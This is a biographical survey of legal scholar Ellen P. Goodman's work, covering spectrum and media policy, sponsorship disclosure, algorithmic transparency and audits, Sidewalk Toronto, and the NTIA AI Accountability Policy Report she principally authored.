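# Ellen P. Goodman: career and work in information law and AI accountability

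## Education, communications law practice and media policy research, 1988 to 2015

Ellen P. Goodman is a scholar of information law, the law on how people and organisations make, carry, disclose and control information. The field includes media and telecommunications regulation, privacy and free speech. Goodman is Distinguished Professor at Rutgers Law School in New Jersey and a co-founder of the Rutgers Institute for Information Policy and Law (RIIPL). Readers in AI policy are most likely to know her as the principal author of the US government's 2024 AI Accountability Policy Report, much of which concerns what AI companies should disclose and to whom. By then she had spent two decades studying what happens when the law requires companies in older industries, such as broadcasters and cigarette makers, to disclose information.

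Goodman's early work dealt with spectrum, the range of radio frequencies that governments allocate to broadcasters, phone networks and other users. In *Spectrum Rights in the Telecosm to Come*, Goodman (2004) pointed out that ninety percent of spectrum use is concentrated in the lowest one percent of frequencies, which suit mobile phones, broadcasting and satellites best. Transmitters on the same or neighbouring frequencies in one area tend to interfere with each other, and governments originally gave this interference as their reason for regulating radio.

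Two federal bodies manage radio spectrum in the United States. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), a regulator, decides which services may use which bands, sets technical rules and issues licences to private users and local governments, mostly by auction. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, advises the president on communications policy and manages the frequencies that federal agencies themselves use. It does not regulate companies, so it can only recommend duties for them. Goodman was a visiting scholar at the FCC in 2010 and 2011 and became a senior advisor at NTIA in 2022.

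### Training and law practice

Goodman graduated from Harvard College in 1988 and from Harvard Law School in 1992, then clerked for a year for Judge Norma L. Shapiro of the federal district court in Philadelphia. In 1993 she joined Covington & Burling, a Washington law firm. Her curriculum vitae on the Rutgers Law School site lists her as an associate at the firm until 2000, a partner from 2000 to 2002, and of counsel, a looser senior affiliation, until 2009. She kept that affiliation for about six years while teaching.

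Goodman's clients included communications companies, industry associations, venture funds, journalists, governments and nonprofits. She advised them on American and European law, litigated challenges to communications statutes and rules, and drafted licensing, programming and distribution agreements.

Goodman worked repeatedly on digital television in these years. Stations were preparing to move from analogue to digital signals, which raised the questions of which frequencies each would get and whether it should pay for them. She spoke on the policy at the Brookings Institution in May 1996 and on the allotment of digital channels at the broadcasters' national convention in April 1997. The same year she published "Digital Television and the Allure of Auctions", an article on what its subtitle calls the "birth and stillbirth" of digital television legislation. Congress had given the FCC power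 to auction licences in 1993, but the law exempted the digital licences of existing television stations. Her earlier piece in the *Washington Post*, from August 1995, was subtitled "Why the FCC Must Police the Airwaves". She kept a qualified version of that view after she became an academic.

### Spectrum and the limits of openness

Goodman joined Rutgers School of Law-Camden as an associate professor in 2003. The school's catalogue entry for 2006 to 2008, *Ellen P. Goodman*, listed her subjects as intellectual property, media law and property law, and her research interests as property rights in spectrum and media policy for the digital age.

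The 2004 spectrum article draws on property law and addresses a dispute between two groups of reformers. One followed the economist Ronald Coase, who proposed in 1959 that the government should define private rights in frequencies and let owners trade them. The other, which included the legal scholars Yochai Benkler and Lawrence Lessig, wanted a commons in which anyone could transmit with a device that kept interference low. Both groups expected their reform to end the FCC's practice of weighing rival claims in the name of "the public interest". Goodman thought neither group had worked out what would happen when two users interfered with each other.

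She argues that spectrum behaves partly like land and partly like air. In the land-like conflicts, one system degrades another, as one landowner may harm another. If the first operator has broken the terms of its licence, the case resembles trespass. More often, both operate lawfully but their systems are incompatible, and the case resembles nuisance, the law that governs smoke and noise between neighbours. Courts in nuisance cases weigh the usefulness of the competing activities, so a judge hearing a spectrum case would do what the FCC does now, but with less engineering knowledge. The air-like conflicts are even less suited to court, because hundreds of weak transmitters raise the background noise for everybody, no single one is to blame, and few victims lose enough to sue.

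For disputes that resemble those over land, Goodman adapted four remedies from a classic scheme by the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and A. Douglas Melamed and suggested when to use each.

| Remedy | Whom it tends to favour | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| The victim can have the interference stopped | Existing service | Simple disputes; services such as broadcasting that do not control their audience's receivers |
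| The victim can collect damages but cannot stop it | Existing service, depending on the award | Complex disputes between different services; services that do not control receivers |
| The interferer may carry on unless the victim pays it to stop | New entrant | Simple disputes; closed systems whose operators control the receivers |
| The victim can stop it but must compensate the interferer | New entrant, depending on the award | Complex disputes between different services; closed systems |

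The scheme's reasoning about receivers depends on who controls them. A broadcaster cannot choose the receivers people buy, so leaving it exposed to interference will not make it invest in better ones. An operator that controls its own receivers can respond by improving them. The FCC had leaned towards the remedy that protects whoever arrived first.

Property theorists such as Thomas Hazlett answered defences of the FCC by arguing that the government took control of the airwaves partly because that suited incumbent broadcasters. Goodman conceded that the preference for incumbents might reflect nothing more than their power. She wanted the FCC to have to state which rule it was applying and why, which would expose the cases in which politics had driven the result. In a later book chapter, *Spectrum Policy and the Public Interest*, she again complained that the tradeoffs in spectrum policy,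 and their costs, too often stay hidden.

Goodman was less hopeful about openness on its own. A commons needs technical standards, which private bodies would probably write. These bodies might shut out new competitors or favour city users over rural ones. Rules on openness and participation could reassure equipment makers, she wrote, but would do "very little" about the public's concern over which technologies flourish and whom they serve. To address that concern, she considered substantive criteria for standards and a forum where users could complain to a regulator with the power to order changes.

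In February 2006 she took a short version of the programme to NTIA. In *Spectrum Policy Reform* (Goodman 2006), she wrote that change was hindered by the fear of handing windfalls to existing users and by the lack of a good way to settle disputes. She proposed defining who has a right to cause interference and who has a duty to accept it, charging in some cases for enhanced rights, and letting administrative law judges build a body of decisions on liability.

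### Scarce attention, public media and RIIPL

A second article, *Media policy out of the box* (Goodman, 2004), dealt with media content rather than spectrum. It distinguished two reasons for government to intervene in media markets. Markets may fail to supply programmes that small audiences want, which she called a narrow failure. They may also fail to supply material that audiences do not currently want but that supports democratic debate and social solidarity. This broad failure can occur in a market that is working well.

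Goodman argued that older media policy assumed content was scarce and attention abundant, and that digital media had reversed the two. A rule requiring every station to carry public affairs programmes reaches an audience when there are three channels, but almost nobody when there are hundreds. She concluded that the government should focus on subsidising strong public service media, an approach she also thought safer under the First Amendment. Her premise poses some difficulty for this proposal too, because subsidies pay for programmes but do not ensure that people watch them. The article is about programming, but the premise applies equally to disclosure, since even an accurate notice does not inform people who have no time to read it.

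Much of Goodman's work over the next decade concerned public media. She wrote about television and pluralism with Monroe Price of the University of Pennsylvania in *Public Television and Pluralistic Ideals* (Goodman and Price, 2008), and addressed the boards of the Public Broadcasting Service in 2008 and the Corporation for Public Broadcasting in 2010. She also advised the Obama campaign and transition team on media law, according to Rutgers School of Law-Camden. With Anne Chen, she wrote about the design of a successor system in *Modeling policy for new public service media networks* (Goodman and Chen, 2010), which began from a consensus that public broadcasting had to change as much as the networks and business models around it had.

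Goodman was a Distinguished Visiting Scholar at the FCC in 2010 and 2011. She had advocated public media subsidies, and she joined the agency while commercial newsrooms were shrinking. She was principal author of the roughly fifty-page section on nonprofit media in *Information Needs of Communities* (2011), the FCC's study of local news and information, which Steven Waldman edited. In September 2010 she also testified before a New Jersey legislative task force on the state's public broadcasting.

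Rutgers Law School credits Goodman as co-founder and co-director of RIIPL, which gave this work a base at the university. The institute was active by May 2012, when it held an event with the New America Foundation, a Washington think tank, on the future of the public interest in the broadband age. RIIPL says it studies how information flows are regulated and how they affect society, which covers digital platforms, privacy, intellectual property and the algorithms that governments use. Its faculty and fellows do research, testify and advise policymakers, often with computer scientists and economists. It also runs a certificate in intellectual property law.

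Around 2015, Goodman launched the RIIPL News Law Project, with a grant from the Geraldine R. Dodge Foundation, to help new digital news ventures that lacked the in-house lawyers of larger press organisations. Rutgers reported that law students on both campuses served an apprenticeship in the project, learning to guide journalists through the legal questions of newsgathering.

### Hidden sponsorship

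Goodman made her fullest case for mandatory disclosure in *Stealth marketing and editorial integrity* (2006), which concerns advertising that does not look like advertising, such as payola (secret payment for airing a song), product placement and sponsored journalism. Federal law had long required broadcasters to name their sponsors, but it did not cover blogs and video games, where these practices were spreading. Goodman proposed extending the requirement to other media in a form that did not depend on the technology.

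The usual reason for regulating advertising is that a false claim leads a buyer to a bad purchase. Goodman's proposal, which drew on Coase and the social theorist Jürgen Habermas, instead identified a harm to public discussion itself. The blog post *Ellen Goodman on peer advertising* (2007) reports a February 2007 talk that shows why she needed this argument. If consumers learn to distrust every product review, no review misleads them, and the consumer-protection case for regulation disappears. But public discussion is still harmed, because people can no longer assume that an enthusiastic stranger is sincere.

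Goodman also argued in the talk that a sponsor should disclose its relationship with a speaker whenever the audience might not realize it exists. She would not regulate a fan who praises a product without pay, because regulating such speech would do more harm than good. A fake fan blog run by a company, such as Sony's for its PSP games console, is plainly commercial speech. The hard case was a blog about happy Wal-Mart workers, whose author insisted he was independent even though a group sponsored by Wal-Mart paid for the blog.

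The *Texas Law Review*'s online companion published critical responses, including Anderson (2007), *Hidden Agendas*, and Wagner (2006), *Comments on Stealth Marketing and Editorial Integrity*. In another response, *Stealth Risks of Regulating Stealth Marketing*, the internet-law scholar Eric Goldman (2007) asked why consumers want to know the source of content, and whether their distrust of marketing leads them to discount good information. He also warned about the drawbacks of "noisy" disclosures. In *Regulating “Stealth” Marketing*, he added that newspaper editors, like marketers, can manipulate readers, that Goodman never defined stealth marketing precisely, and that he had seen no research on whether the broadcast rules worked after four decades in force.

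Goodman's discourse theory answers the first of these points. People care about the source because they use it to judge sincerity, even when the content is true. The theory does not answer the last point, because labels could damage the trust Goodman wanted to protect if they also make audiences distrust honest material. Only evidence about how people respond to labels can settle that. Her theory supports sponsorship disclosure but does not show that the existing kind achieves its purpose.

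### Graphic warnings and free speech

Cigarette warnings raise a harder free speech problem than notices identifying a sponsor, because they urge people, more or less openly, not to smoke, and the government is making a company carry that message against its own product. In 2012, one federal appeals court upheld the law that called for graphic warnings, but another, the D.C. Circuit, struck down the particular images the Food and Drug Administration had chosen for cigarette packs. The government then withdrew the rule requiring them.

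The dispute was about whether *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* applied. Under that Supreme Court decision, courts review compelled disclosures leniently if they are purely factual and uncontroversial. According to *The Future of Government-Mandated Health Warnings*, the D.C. Circuit declined to review the images leniently because they were not meant to correct consumer deception and were not purely factual.

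In *Visual gut punch*, Goodman (2014) disputed the ruling's underlying view that the government had gone from informing smokers to manipulating them. She argued that warnings necessarily mix fact with value, because putting a danger on a label implies that people should avoid it. A warning should therefore raise constitutional concern only where the norm it implies is controversial. Drawing on communications research into how people process messages, she also concluded that emotion does not switch off reasoning, so readers can still judge a warning that stirs their feelings. In her view, if courts strike down large pictorial warnings, they must do so because of the burden on the company that has to print them.

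The obvious legal objection rests on the word "purely" in the *Zauderer* test. Showing that an image conveys facts does not show that it conveys only facts. This objection appeared in a 2017 blog post about a new article on graphic warning labels, where it was directed at other researchers who had found that viewers rate pictorial warnings as informative. It also applies to Goodman's argument, if that argument is read as an interpretation of the existing test. She would have to reply that the test itself is wrong, and her article does criticise *Zauderer* from the standpoint of consumer autonomy. If every warning carries a value, a strict reading of "purely" rules out plain text as well as pictures. Companies had already begun to use the D.C. Circuit's reasoning against written country-of-origin labels. The word "controversial" is a weakness in her alternative, since a company that objects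 to a label has an incentive to create a controversy.

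## Research on public algorithms, online platforms and audits, 2016 to 2022

Goodman began writing about algorithms around 2016. That August she and the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich published a post titled "Revealing Algorithmic Rankers", and in March 2017 she spoke at a summit on city government about using open records laws to hold algorithms to account, according to Rutgers Law School. These laws require public bodies to release documents on request, with exceptions such as trade secrets.

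### Open records and predictive algorithms

Goodman and the law professor Robert Brauneis tested how much a citizen could learn this way about the predictive software that state and local governments use. They chose these governments because decisions at that level affect people directly, and because understaffed agencies tend to hand the analysis to outside vendors. A vendor may then make policy choices that neither the agency nor the public sees. For instance, a vendor designing software that scores defendants before trial has to balance the risk of detaining people needlessly against the risk of releasing people who will offend again.

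*Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018) reports on 42 open records requests that Brauneis and Goodman filed in 23 states about six prediction programs. They picked the most widely used and well-reviewed programs, which came from companies, nonprofits and partnerships between universities and the private sector. They wanted to learn from the documents what policy judgments each program contained and whether it was useful and fair, but in almost every case the documents did not provide enough information.

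Over-broad claims of trade secrecy were one obstacle to disclosure, but Brauneis and Goodman thought secrecy mattered less than most people assumed. Citizens rarely need the code itself. They benefit more from knowing what the agency wanted the program to do, how the vendor built it, and whether anyone checked that it worked. Open records laws cover only documents that an agency holds. If the agency never wrote down its objectives, or the vendor didn't share its design choices, even a cooperative official has little to release.

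Most of their remedy therefore applies before anyone files a request. They recommend that governments record their objectives and how they implement and validate an algorithm, and they list eight types of information that these records should contain. Contractors should tell the agency enough about the algorithm's development, and agencies and courts should treat trade secrecy as the narrow exception that the law intends.

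The study covered six prominent programs rather than a random sample, though obscure programs are unlikely to be better documented. It measured what outsiders could find out and did not test whether the programs were inaccurate or unfair. In a 2022 paper on smart-city technology, the National Freedom of Information Coalition (NFOIC) wrote that public records laws may be "woefully inadequate" for the purpose. It noted that many of the records are audio and video files, and that cities often withhold even the purchase contracts. New Orleans gave a local news organisation, The Lens, incomplete and inaccurate records. Better record-keeping, the main reform that Brauneis and Goodman proposed, would do little to make an unwilling city answer records requests.

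Goodman also advised cities directly. She served on Pittsburgh's algorithmic task force and on a smart-cities advisory body in Philadelphia.

### Sidewalk Toronto

Freedom of information law did not apply at all in her next large case. Waterfront Toronto is a public corporation that the Canadian, Ontario and Toronto governments set up in 2001 to redevelop the city's waterfront. In October 2017 it announced that Sidewalk Labs, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, would help plan a neighbourhood full of sensors and data-driven services at Quayside, a twelve-acre site. Botero Arcila (2025), in *How the Law Makes Smart Cities Unaccountable*, describes the project as the largest smart-city project planned in North America or Europe.

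Goodman and Powles (2019), in *Urbanism Under Google*, examined the project's first eighteen months, before Sidewalk released its master plan. Julia Powles is a scholar of law and technology at the University of Western Australia. Much of the article chronicles what the public was not told. Waterfront Toronto's board had only days to consider the first agreement, and the prime minister, the premier and the mayor were already due to announce it. The parties published a four-page summary but kept the full twenty-nine-page agreement confidential. A freedom of information request about the confidentiality clause alone also failed. The full text came out in July 2018, on the day a new agreement replaced it.

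The size of the project was also unclear. City officials understood it to cover Quayside, but the agreement also described future use of its methods across the 880-acre eastern waterfront. Sidewalk was contributing about $50 million, while governments were spending C$1.25 billion on flood protection that would make the larger area fit for development. Sidewalk said it had consulted 20,000 people. Goodman and Powles replied that its public meetings had focused on building materials and amenities and given little attention to data collection, procurement and intellectual property.

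They argue that whoever controls the "digital layer" takes over some of the work of government, even if the city still makes the formal rules. Sidewalk used this term for the sensors, data and software through which people would use the neighbourhood's streets, buildings and services. In their plainest example, Sidewalk proposed rubbish chutes that would distinguish recycling from other waste and charge households for what they threw away. The city could set the fees, but it would get the data through an app, on the same terms as any other user. Sidewalk also wanted to replace zoning by type of use with limits on effects such as noise and traffic, which sensors would monitor. It offered to build that system too, although it hoped to develop land under the same rules.

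Goodman and Powles also worried about running a city as a platform, which matches users to services according to demand. If more people at a given moment want to play soccer on a field than want it reseeded, the platform will supply soccer. It responds to wants that are easy to measure and express immediately, and may miss slower collective interests. Better terms for the city would not fix this, because the problem comes from what the system measures.

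Goodman and Powles used Google Fiber, an earlier venture that offered fast broadband to American cities, to show how a city can lose its bargaining power. Kansas City, Missouri, gave the company free use of city facilities and let it choose where to build. Wealthier neighbourhoods signed up in larger numbers, and Google did not build where demand lagged. In Louisville, Kentucky, it tried burying cable in very shallow trenches, then left in 2019 with streets cracked and conduits exposed. It later agreed to pay the city $3.84 million for repairs. Goodman and Powles grant that Kansas City got better broadband, but they object that the cities gave up control of public rights-of-way without keeping any means of controlling the company. Goodman had raised similar questions about the terms for using spectrum.

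The evidence for the secrecy is strong because it includes the agreements and the findings of Ontario's auditor general. The warnings about the digital layer are predictions based on Sidewalk's proposals, which left open who would run it. They were never tested because Sidewalk withdrew in May 2020, citing financial uncertainty from the Covid-19 pandemic, after two and a half years of controversy over data and the parties' secret financial commitments, according to *Can a Smart City Exist as Commons*. Goodman and Powles had allowed that a digital layer under public control could conceivably serve the public interest, which makes control the central issue. They address it only briefly, calling for contract terms, regulation or alternative systems that would stop a city from depending on one company's software interface, but they don't design any of these.

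### Platforms, friction and labels

Online platforms were Goodman's other main subject in these years. She was a senior fellow at the Digital Innovation and Democracy Initiative of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank on relations between the United States and Europe. She began publishing there in 2019, when she wrote on Section 230, the American law that shields platforms from liability for most of what their users post. With Karen Kornbluh, a former US ambassador, she published "How to Regulate the Internet" in 2019, a roadmap for protecting democracy against disinformation in 2020, and a paper on why user interface design matters for democracy in 2021. She also gave a talk at the fund in October 2019 called "A New Digital Agency".

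Goodman developed the idea of friction, meaning interface design that slows the spread of content, in a 2020 paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute and in "Information Fidelity and Friction", a 2021 law review article. A platform might, for example, ask users to pause before they share a post. The post stays up, so nobody has to rule on whether it is true, which makes friction easier to reconcile with free speech than removal. But a general delay also slows accurate and urgent news, and a platform that wants to slow only falsehoods has to judge content to identify them.

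Goodman also began to study labels empirically. In 2022 she and Orestis Papakyriakopoulos published a study of the labels Twitter had attached to Donald Trump's election tweets, looking at the spread of misinformation and user engagement. A 2023 study with four other co-authors examined traffic-light labels on political advertising and how credible people found the source and the message. This was the kind of evidence Goldman had found missing for sponsorship notices.

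### What an algorithmic audit has to settle

Labels and records work only if someone reads and understands what they disclose. With complex algorithms that may be impossible, because it is hard to explain how a model gets from data to prediction, even with the code in hand. An auditor can instead investigate the system on the public's behalf. Goodman and Julia Tréhu, a fellow at the German Marshall Fund, examined this approach in the fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022).

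They supported audits but thought the word had no settled meaning. Some laws used "audit" for a company's review of itself and others for a rigorous outside investigation. This vagueness allows what they call audit-washing, in which a company uses a weak audit to claim compliance with laws or norms when it may not comply. For any audit, they asked who conducts it, what it covers, and why and how it is done.

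Choosing who conducts an audit involves a trade-off between access and independence. A company's own auditors can see everything and can have a product changed before release, but outsiders cannot verify what they report. Outside auditors are more believable, but they usually arrive later, have less access, and may also be working for the company. HireVue, which sells AI hiring software, advertised that its product had passed a civil rights audit. Critics questioned the auditors' independence and the audit's scope, and anyone who wanted to read the result had to sign a nondisclosure agreement. Researchers and journalists who investigate without a company's consent avoid this dependence but risk being sued or prosecuted for how they obtain data.

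Auditors have to choose which parts of a system to examine and at what stage. Code is one part, but training data matters too, as do the people who choose the system's objectives and override its recommendations. When Elon Musk promised to publish Twitter's ranking algorithm, critics replied that code alone would not make its decisions understandable, much as Brauneis and Goodman had argued about government software. An examination before release can help developers catch problems, but an auditor has to examine a product in use to find out whether it works as promised.

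An audit may check compliance with a law or assure customers that a system does what its maker claims. These purposes differ, since a system can perform as advertised and still discriminate unlawfully. The last question, how to audit, is about methods and standards. Fairness alone has many competing measures, and it can conflict with accuracy or privacy. According to Computer Weekly's *AI accountability held back by ‘audit-washing’ practices*, Goodman and Tréhu wanted standards to be based on consensus where possible and clearly stated where there was none. They thought it "not ideal" for auditors to propose their own.

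Goodman and Tréhu also distinguish an audit, which applies standards set by a third party, from an assessment, which checks a company against its own goals. They illustrate the danger of relying on assessments with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which often settles privacy cases by requiring a company to obtain an outside assessment. Google submitted one suggesting perfect compliance for a period in which several court rulings had gone against it, some suggesting that it had broken federal wiretapping law.

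The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks they create and undergo a yearly outside audit. Goodman and Tréhu point out that the auditors need not investigate the risks independently. They check that the platform did its risk assessment and that its countermeasures fit its own findings. On this account, a central part of the EU's "audit" is closer to an assessment.

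### Facebook's civil rights audit

Their main case study is an audit that Facebook commissioned in 2018 under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups. Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union, led it with the lawyer Megan Cacace, and their 89-page final report appeared in July 2020. Murphy and Cacace called Facebook's approach to civil rights "too reactive and piecemeal" and described its decision to leave up certain posts by Trump as a significant setback. Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, promised to adopt more of their proposals but not all of them, and the company had no obligation to adopt any.

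Goodman and Tréhu treat this as a warning about audit-washing. The auditors were clearly identified, but they had no predetermined standard to apply, and their findings triggered no consequences. The audit covered only the United States and, as Goodman and Tréhu acknowledge, was not explicitly about algorithms.

The Facebook audit is an awkward example of audit-washing. The report brought the company damaging headlines, so it is hard to say that it falsely reassured the public. HireVue and the FTC's privacy assessments fit the term better. The problem at Facebook was that independent auditors delivered bad news and the company remained free to ignore much of it. Better answers to Goodman and Tréhu's questions of who, what and how would not have changed that. They acknowledge that reputational damage is not enough to force reform, but none of their four questions is directly about what must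 happen after an audit.

### Whether audits bring accountability

Raji, Xu and colleagues compared audit systems in fields including finance, health care and environmental protection in *Outsider Oversight* (2022), published a few months before Goodman and Tréhu's German Marshall Fund paper. Their list of design features overlaps with Goodman and Tréhu's on scope, independence, access and professional standards, and adds duties to act on or disclose the results. They conclude that audits alone are unlikely to achieve accountability.

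Their larger objection to the policy debate concerns who can start an investigation. Journalists, academics and civil society groups had uncovered many of the worst cases of algorithmic bias, and their findings led to lawsuits, congressional hearings and the withdrawal or redesign of some systems. Yet most legislative proposals focused on audits that companies would run or pay for themselves. Such audits tend to reflect the concerns of customers and regulators. A company that sells policing software, for instance, considers what police departments want, but residents of the areas they patrol may want something else.

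Government auditors can miss things too. The federal body that tests facial recognition software failed for years to measure differences between demographic groups. It began doing so only after an audit by an outside group, the Algorithmic Justice League, and found that some systems were up to a hundred times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

Goodman and Tréhu also discuss outside researchers and the legal risks they run, so the difference is partly one of emphasis. The two papers also classify audits differently. Goodman and Tréhu cite a human rights review of Facebook's role in Myanmar as a company auditing itself without clear standards. Raji and colleagues classify what appears to be the same review as a third-party audit, because Facebook engaged a nonprofit to do it. This supports Goodman and Tréhu's complaint about the vocabulary, and it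 suggests that a law requiring a "third-party audit" leaves much undecided unless it also specifies who chooses and pays the auditor.

The history of financial auditing gives some indication of how soon algorithmic auditing might improve. Goodman and Tréhu recount that England first required financial audits in the mid-nineteenth century, when auditors had no organised profession or uniform standards. In the United States, independent audits became established in financial markets only in the 1930s, after the crash of 1929 led Congress to require audited statements from public companies. The Enron scandal later prompted Congress to create a body to oversee auditors. In the abstract of their September draft, Goodman and Tréhu (2022) called it "fanciful at this stage" to expect algorithmic audits to work like financial ones. They were more hopeful in the published paper about what audits could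 eventually do. Goodman and Tréhu (2023) published a law journal version, *Algorithmic Auditing*, the following year.

Even under stricter standards, a company could misuse a sound result. Raji and colleagues cite Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that advertised perfect accuracy across demographic groups, measured by a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. The claim did not address the main legal complaint against the company, which was about how it had obtained images of people's faces.

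## Senior advisor at NTIA and the AI Accountability Policy Report, 2022 to 2024

Goodman's research on audits led to a second spell in government. In 2022 she took leave from Rutgers to become Senior Advisor for Algorithmic Justice at NTIA, then headed by Alan Davidson, an assistant secretary of commerce. Rutgers Law School announced that she would lead the agency's efforts on AI governance and algorithmic justice, working with its Office of Policy and Planning, and advise on communications platforms and information issues. She stayed about 18 months and left at the end of March 2024, days after NTIA published the report that had been her main project.

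Goodman's job covered more than the concern with bias suggested by the phrase "algorithmic justice". In *AI Accountability Policy with Ellen P. Goodman* (2024), a Technology Policy Institute podcast recorded that April, the economist Tom Lenard asked how the issues under this heading differed from older arguments about privacy. Goodman listed discrimination, privacy, safety, cybersecurity, autonomy and deception as the main concerns about AI. She also took part in interagency consultations and worked on platform regulation while the Supreme Court was considering *Gonzalez v. Google* and *Twitter v. Taamneh*, two cases about platforms' liability for terrorist content.

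Goodman brought the accountability project to NTIA herself. She had been writing about audits while the European Union drafted its AI Act, Britain developed a policy on AI "assurance" and some American states began to require audits. She concluded that these measures would not hold anyone to account without much more infrastructure, and she wanted to find out what it should be.

### From the request for comment to the report

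NTIA began work before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and opened its public consultation afterwards, on 13 April 2023. Its *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) contained 34 questions, with responses due by 12 June. The agency asked which policies would produce reliable evidence that AI systems are legal, effective, safe and otherwise trustworthy. It also asked how supposed accountability measures might hide risks, the concern behind Goodman and Tréhu's paper on audit-washing.

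NTIA received more than 1,440 comments, and an employee read each one. About 1,250 came from individuals and about 175 from organisations. Industry, including trade associations, made up roughly 48 percent of the organisations, advocacy nonprofits 37 percent, and universities and other research bodies 15 percent. A few elected and other government officials also commented.

Goodman's team had asked about technical matters such as the supply of auditors and the content of disclosures, but nearly half of the individuals wrote about generative AI companies training on copyrighted work without consent, pay or credit, and many feared for creative jobs. NTIA left copyright almost entirely to the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office, which had their own inquiries under way, so the individuals' most common complaint had little influence on the recommendations.

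NTIA published the *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman 2024) on 27 March 2024. The agency presented its recommendations as a follow-on to the executive order on AI that President Biden had signed five months earlier. The report credits Goodman as principal author and acknowledges NTIA staff, but "we" in the text refers to the agency, so the positions are NTIA's even where Goodman shares them.

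### The accountability chain

Writers on technology policy often use "accountability" to mean transparency or responsibility. Goodman told the Technology Policy Institute that the project aimed in part to establish a narrower meaning, in which accountability exists only when a company's choices have consequences. This addressed what should follow an audit, a question her 2022 paper with Tréhu had left open. In Goodman's report, NTIA depicted accountability as a chain in which information about an AI system supports its evaluation, and evaluation supports consequences through liability, regulation and the market.

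Companies can publish information about an AI system, or outsiders can obtain it through access to the system's data, code and models. Many developers already published documents such as datasheets, which describe training data, and model cards, which describe a model's intended uses, test results and limits. NTIA complained that each developer chose its own format and level of detail. A reader who finds little about training data in a model card cannot tell whether the developer had little to report or decided to leave information out.

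Developers and deployers also need information from each other. An employer that buys a hiring tool needs to know whether the people in the training data resemble its own applicants. The developer of an image generator needs to know how customers have adapted it and what harm resulted.

An evaluator can use this information to check whether a system does what its maker claims. The answer is often yes or no, and consumer protection law already penalises false claims. An evaluator can also apply outside criteria, such as accuracy or unlawful discrimination, whatever the maker has claimed. Evaluation also includes red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws.

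NTIA reserved the word "audit" for independent evaluations, which removed one of the ambiguities that Goodman and Tréhu had complained about but left another. The report's glossary allows an audit that only verifies a company's claims, while NTIA recommended that audits apply substantive criteria "regardless of claims made". A company that claims very little could easily pass an audit of those claims.

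Consequences come from courts, regulators and customers. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, has made companies destroy algorithms they developed with unlawfully obtained data. NTIA pointed to Energy Star, the government label that helps buyers find efficient appliances, as a model for certifying trustworthy AI. But the agency concentrated on information and evaluation, which are preconditions of accountability by Goodman's own definition, and called the operation of AI liability largely beyond the report's scope. It listed open questions, including whether auditors should be liable for faulty audits, and expected courts, agencies and legislatures to answer them.

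### The job applicant

In a summer 2024 interview with Jakub Kraus, *Ellen P. Goodman on AI Accountability Policy*, Goodman illustrated the chain with a job applicant who believes that an AI system discriminated against them. The law already forbids such discrimination, so the applicant has a remedy in theory. But the applicant may not know that the employer used an AI system, and even one who knows may be unable to prove that it discriminated.

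Each part of the chain removes one of these obstacles. The applicant learns from the employer's notice that software was used in the decision. With access to the data, the applicant's lawyer can start building a case. An evaluation can show whether the system rejected comparable applicants from different groups at different rates, and the developer's records can show whether anyone tested for this before the system was sold. A court or a civil rights agency can then impose the consequence under existing law. In a comment that NTIA cited, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, warned that without such information a plaintiff may be unable to establish even a preliminary case.

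The records can also help an employer or developer that acted properly, because they are evidence of careful work. But a company that suspects its system discriminates has good reason not to volunteer them. The example therefore supports mandatory disclosure more than voluntary disclosure, and NTIA recommended mandatory disclosure only in part.

### Eight recommendations

NTIA sorted its recommendations to the federal government into guidance, support and regulatory requirements. Most would place no direct duty on companies.

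| Group | Recommendation | Effect on companies |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Write guidelines for AI audits and auditors | No direct duty |
| Guidance | Improve standard disclosures and access to systems | No direct duty, though legislation could speed the work |
| Guidance | Recommend how liability rules should apply to AI and where they need additions | No new duty until courts, agencies or legislatures act |
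| Support | Invest in staff, test data, computing power, access tools and international standards | No duty |
| Support | Fund research on testing, access and provenance (where content came from) | No duty |
| Regulatory requirements | Require independent evaluations and inspections of high-risk AI as needed | Binding where an agency has the power and uses it |
| Regulatory requirements | Build government capacity to deal with AI risks across sectors | Mainly a task for government, but could include certification before release |
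| Regulatory requirements | Require sound AI governance from suppliers, contractors and grantees | Binding on organisations that take federal contracts or grants |

In the web summary of its *AI Accountability Policy Report* (2024), NTIA encouraged policymakers to consider each recommendation independently. The agency had no power to impose any of them, and Goodman described it to Kraus as a kind of policy think tank.

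The sixth recommendation, on compulsory evaluation, would change more for private companies than any of the others. It would apply only "in some circumstances", to systems that present a high risk of harming people's rights or safety, and some agencies would first need new legal powers. NTIA conceded in Goodman's report that there might not yet be enough capable auditors to examine every high-risk system, so some requirements might have to start later. For certain systems, it suggested considering a duty to substantiate claims before release and periodically afterwards.

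The contracting recommendation could take effect sooner, because the government can set conditions on what it buys without regulating a whole industry. NTIA hoped that practices adopted for federal customers would spread to the rest of the market. The new cross-sector capacity would include maintaining national registries of high-risk AI deployments and of audits, and a database of reported AI failures. Goodman told Kraus that agencies responsible for drugs, aircraft or employment already had strong legal powers in their own fields but were short of staff, technical skill and computing power. She wanted them to draw on shared expertise.

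### What the report took from finance and medicine

NTIA looked to financial auditing for a way to divide the work between private experts and the state. The managers of an American public company certify claims about its finances and internal controls, and an independent auditor checks those claims. A private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the accounting standards, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) decides whether to recognise them. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers and inspects audit firms and can discipline them. The SEC approves that board's rules and budget.

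NTIA drew on the comments to list possible ways to adapt this system. A similar board could train AI auditors, assess their qualifications and rule on conflicts of interest. Public companies that develop or deploy AI could assess their own controls over AI risk each year and have an auditor attest to the assessment. The report's eight recommendations do not include a new board. The accounting firm PwC, which sells audits and so has an interest in the comparison, called financial reporting the "gold standard" for AI accountability.

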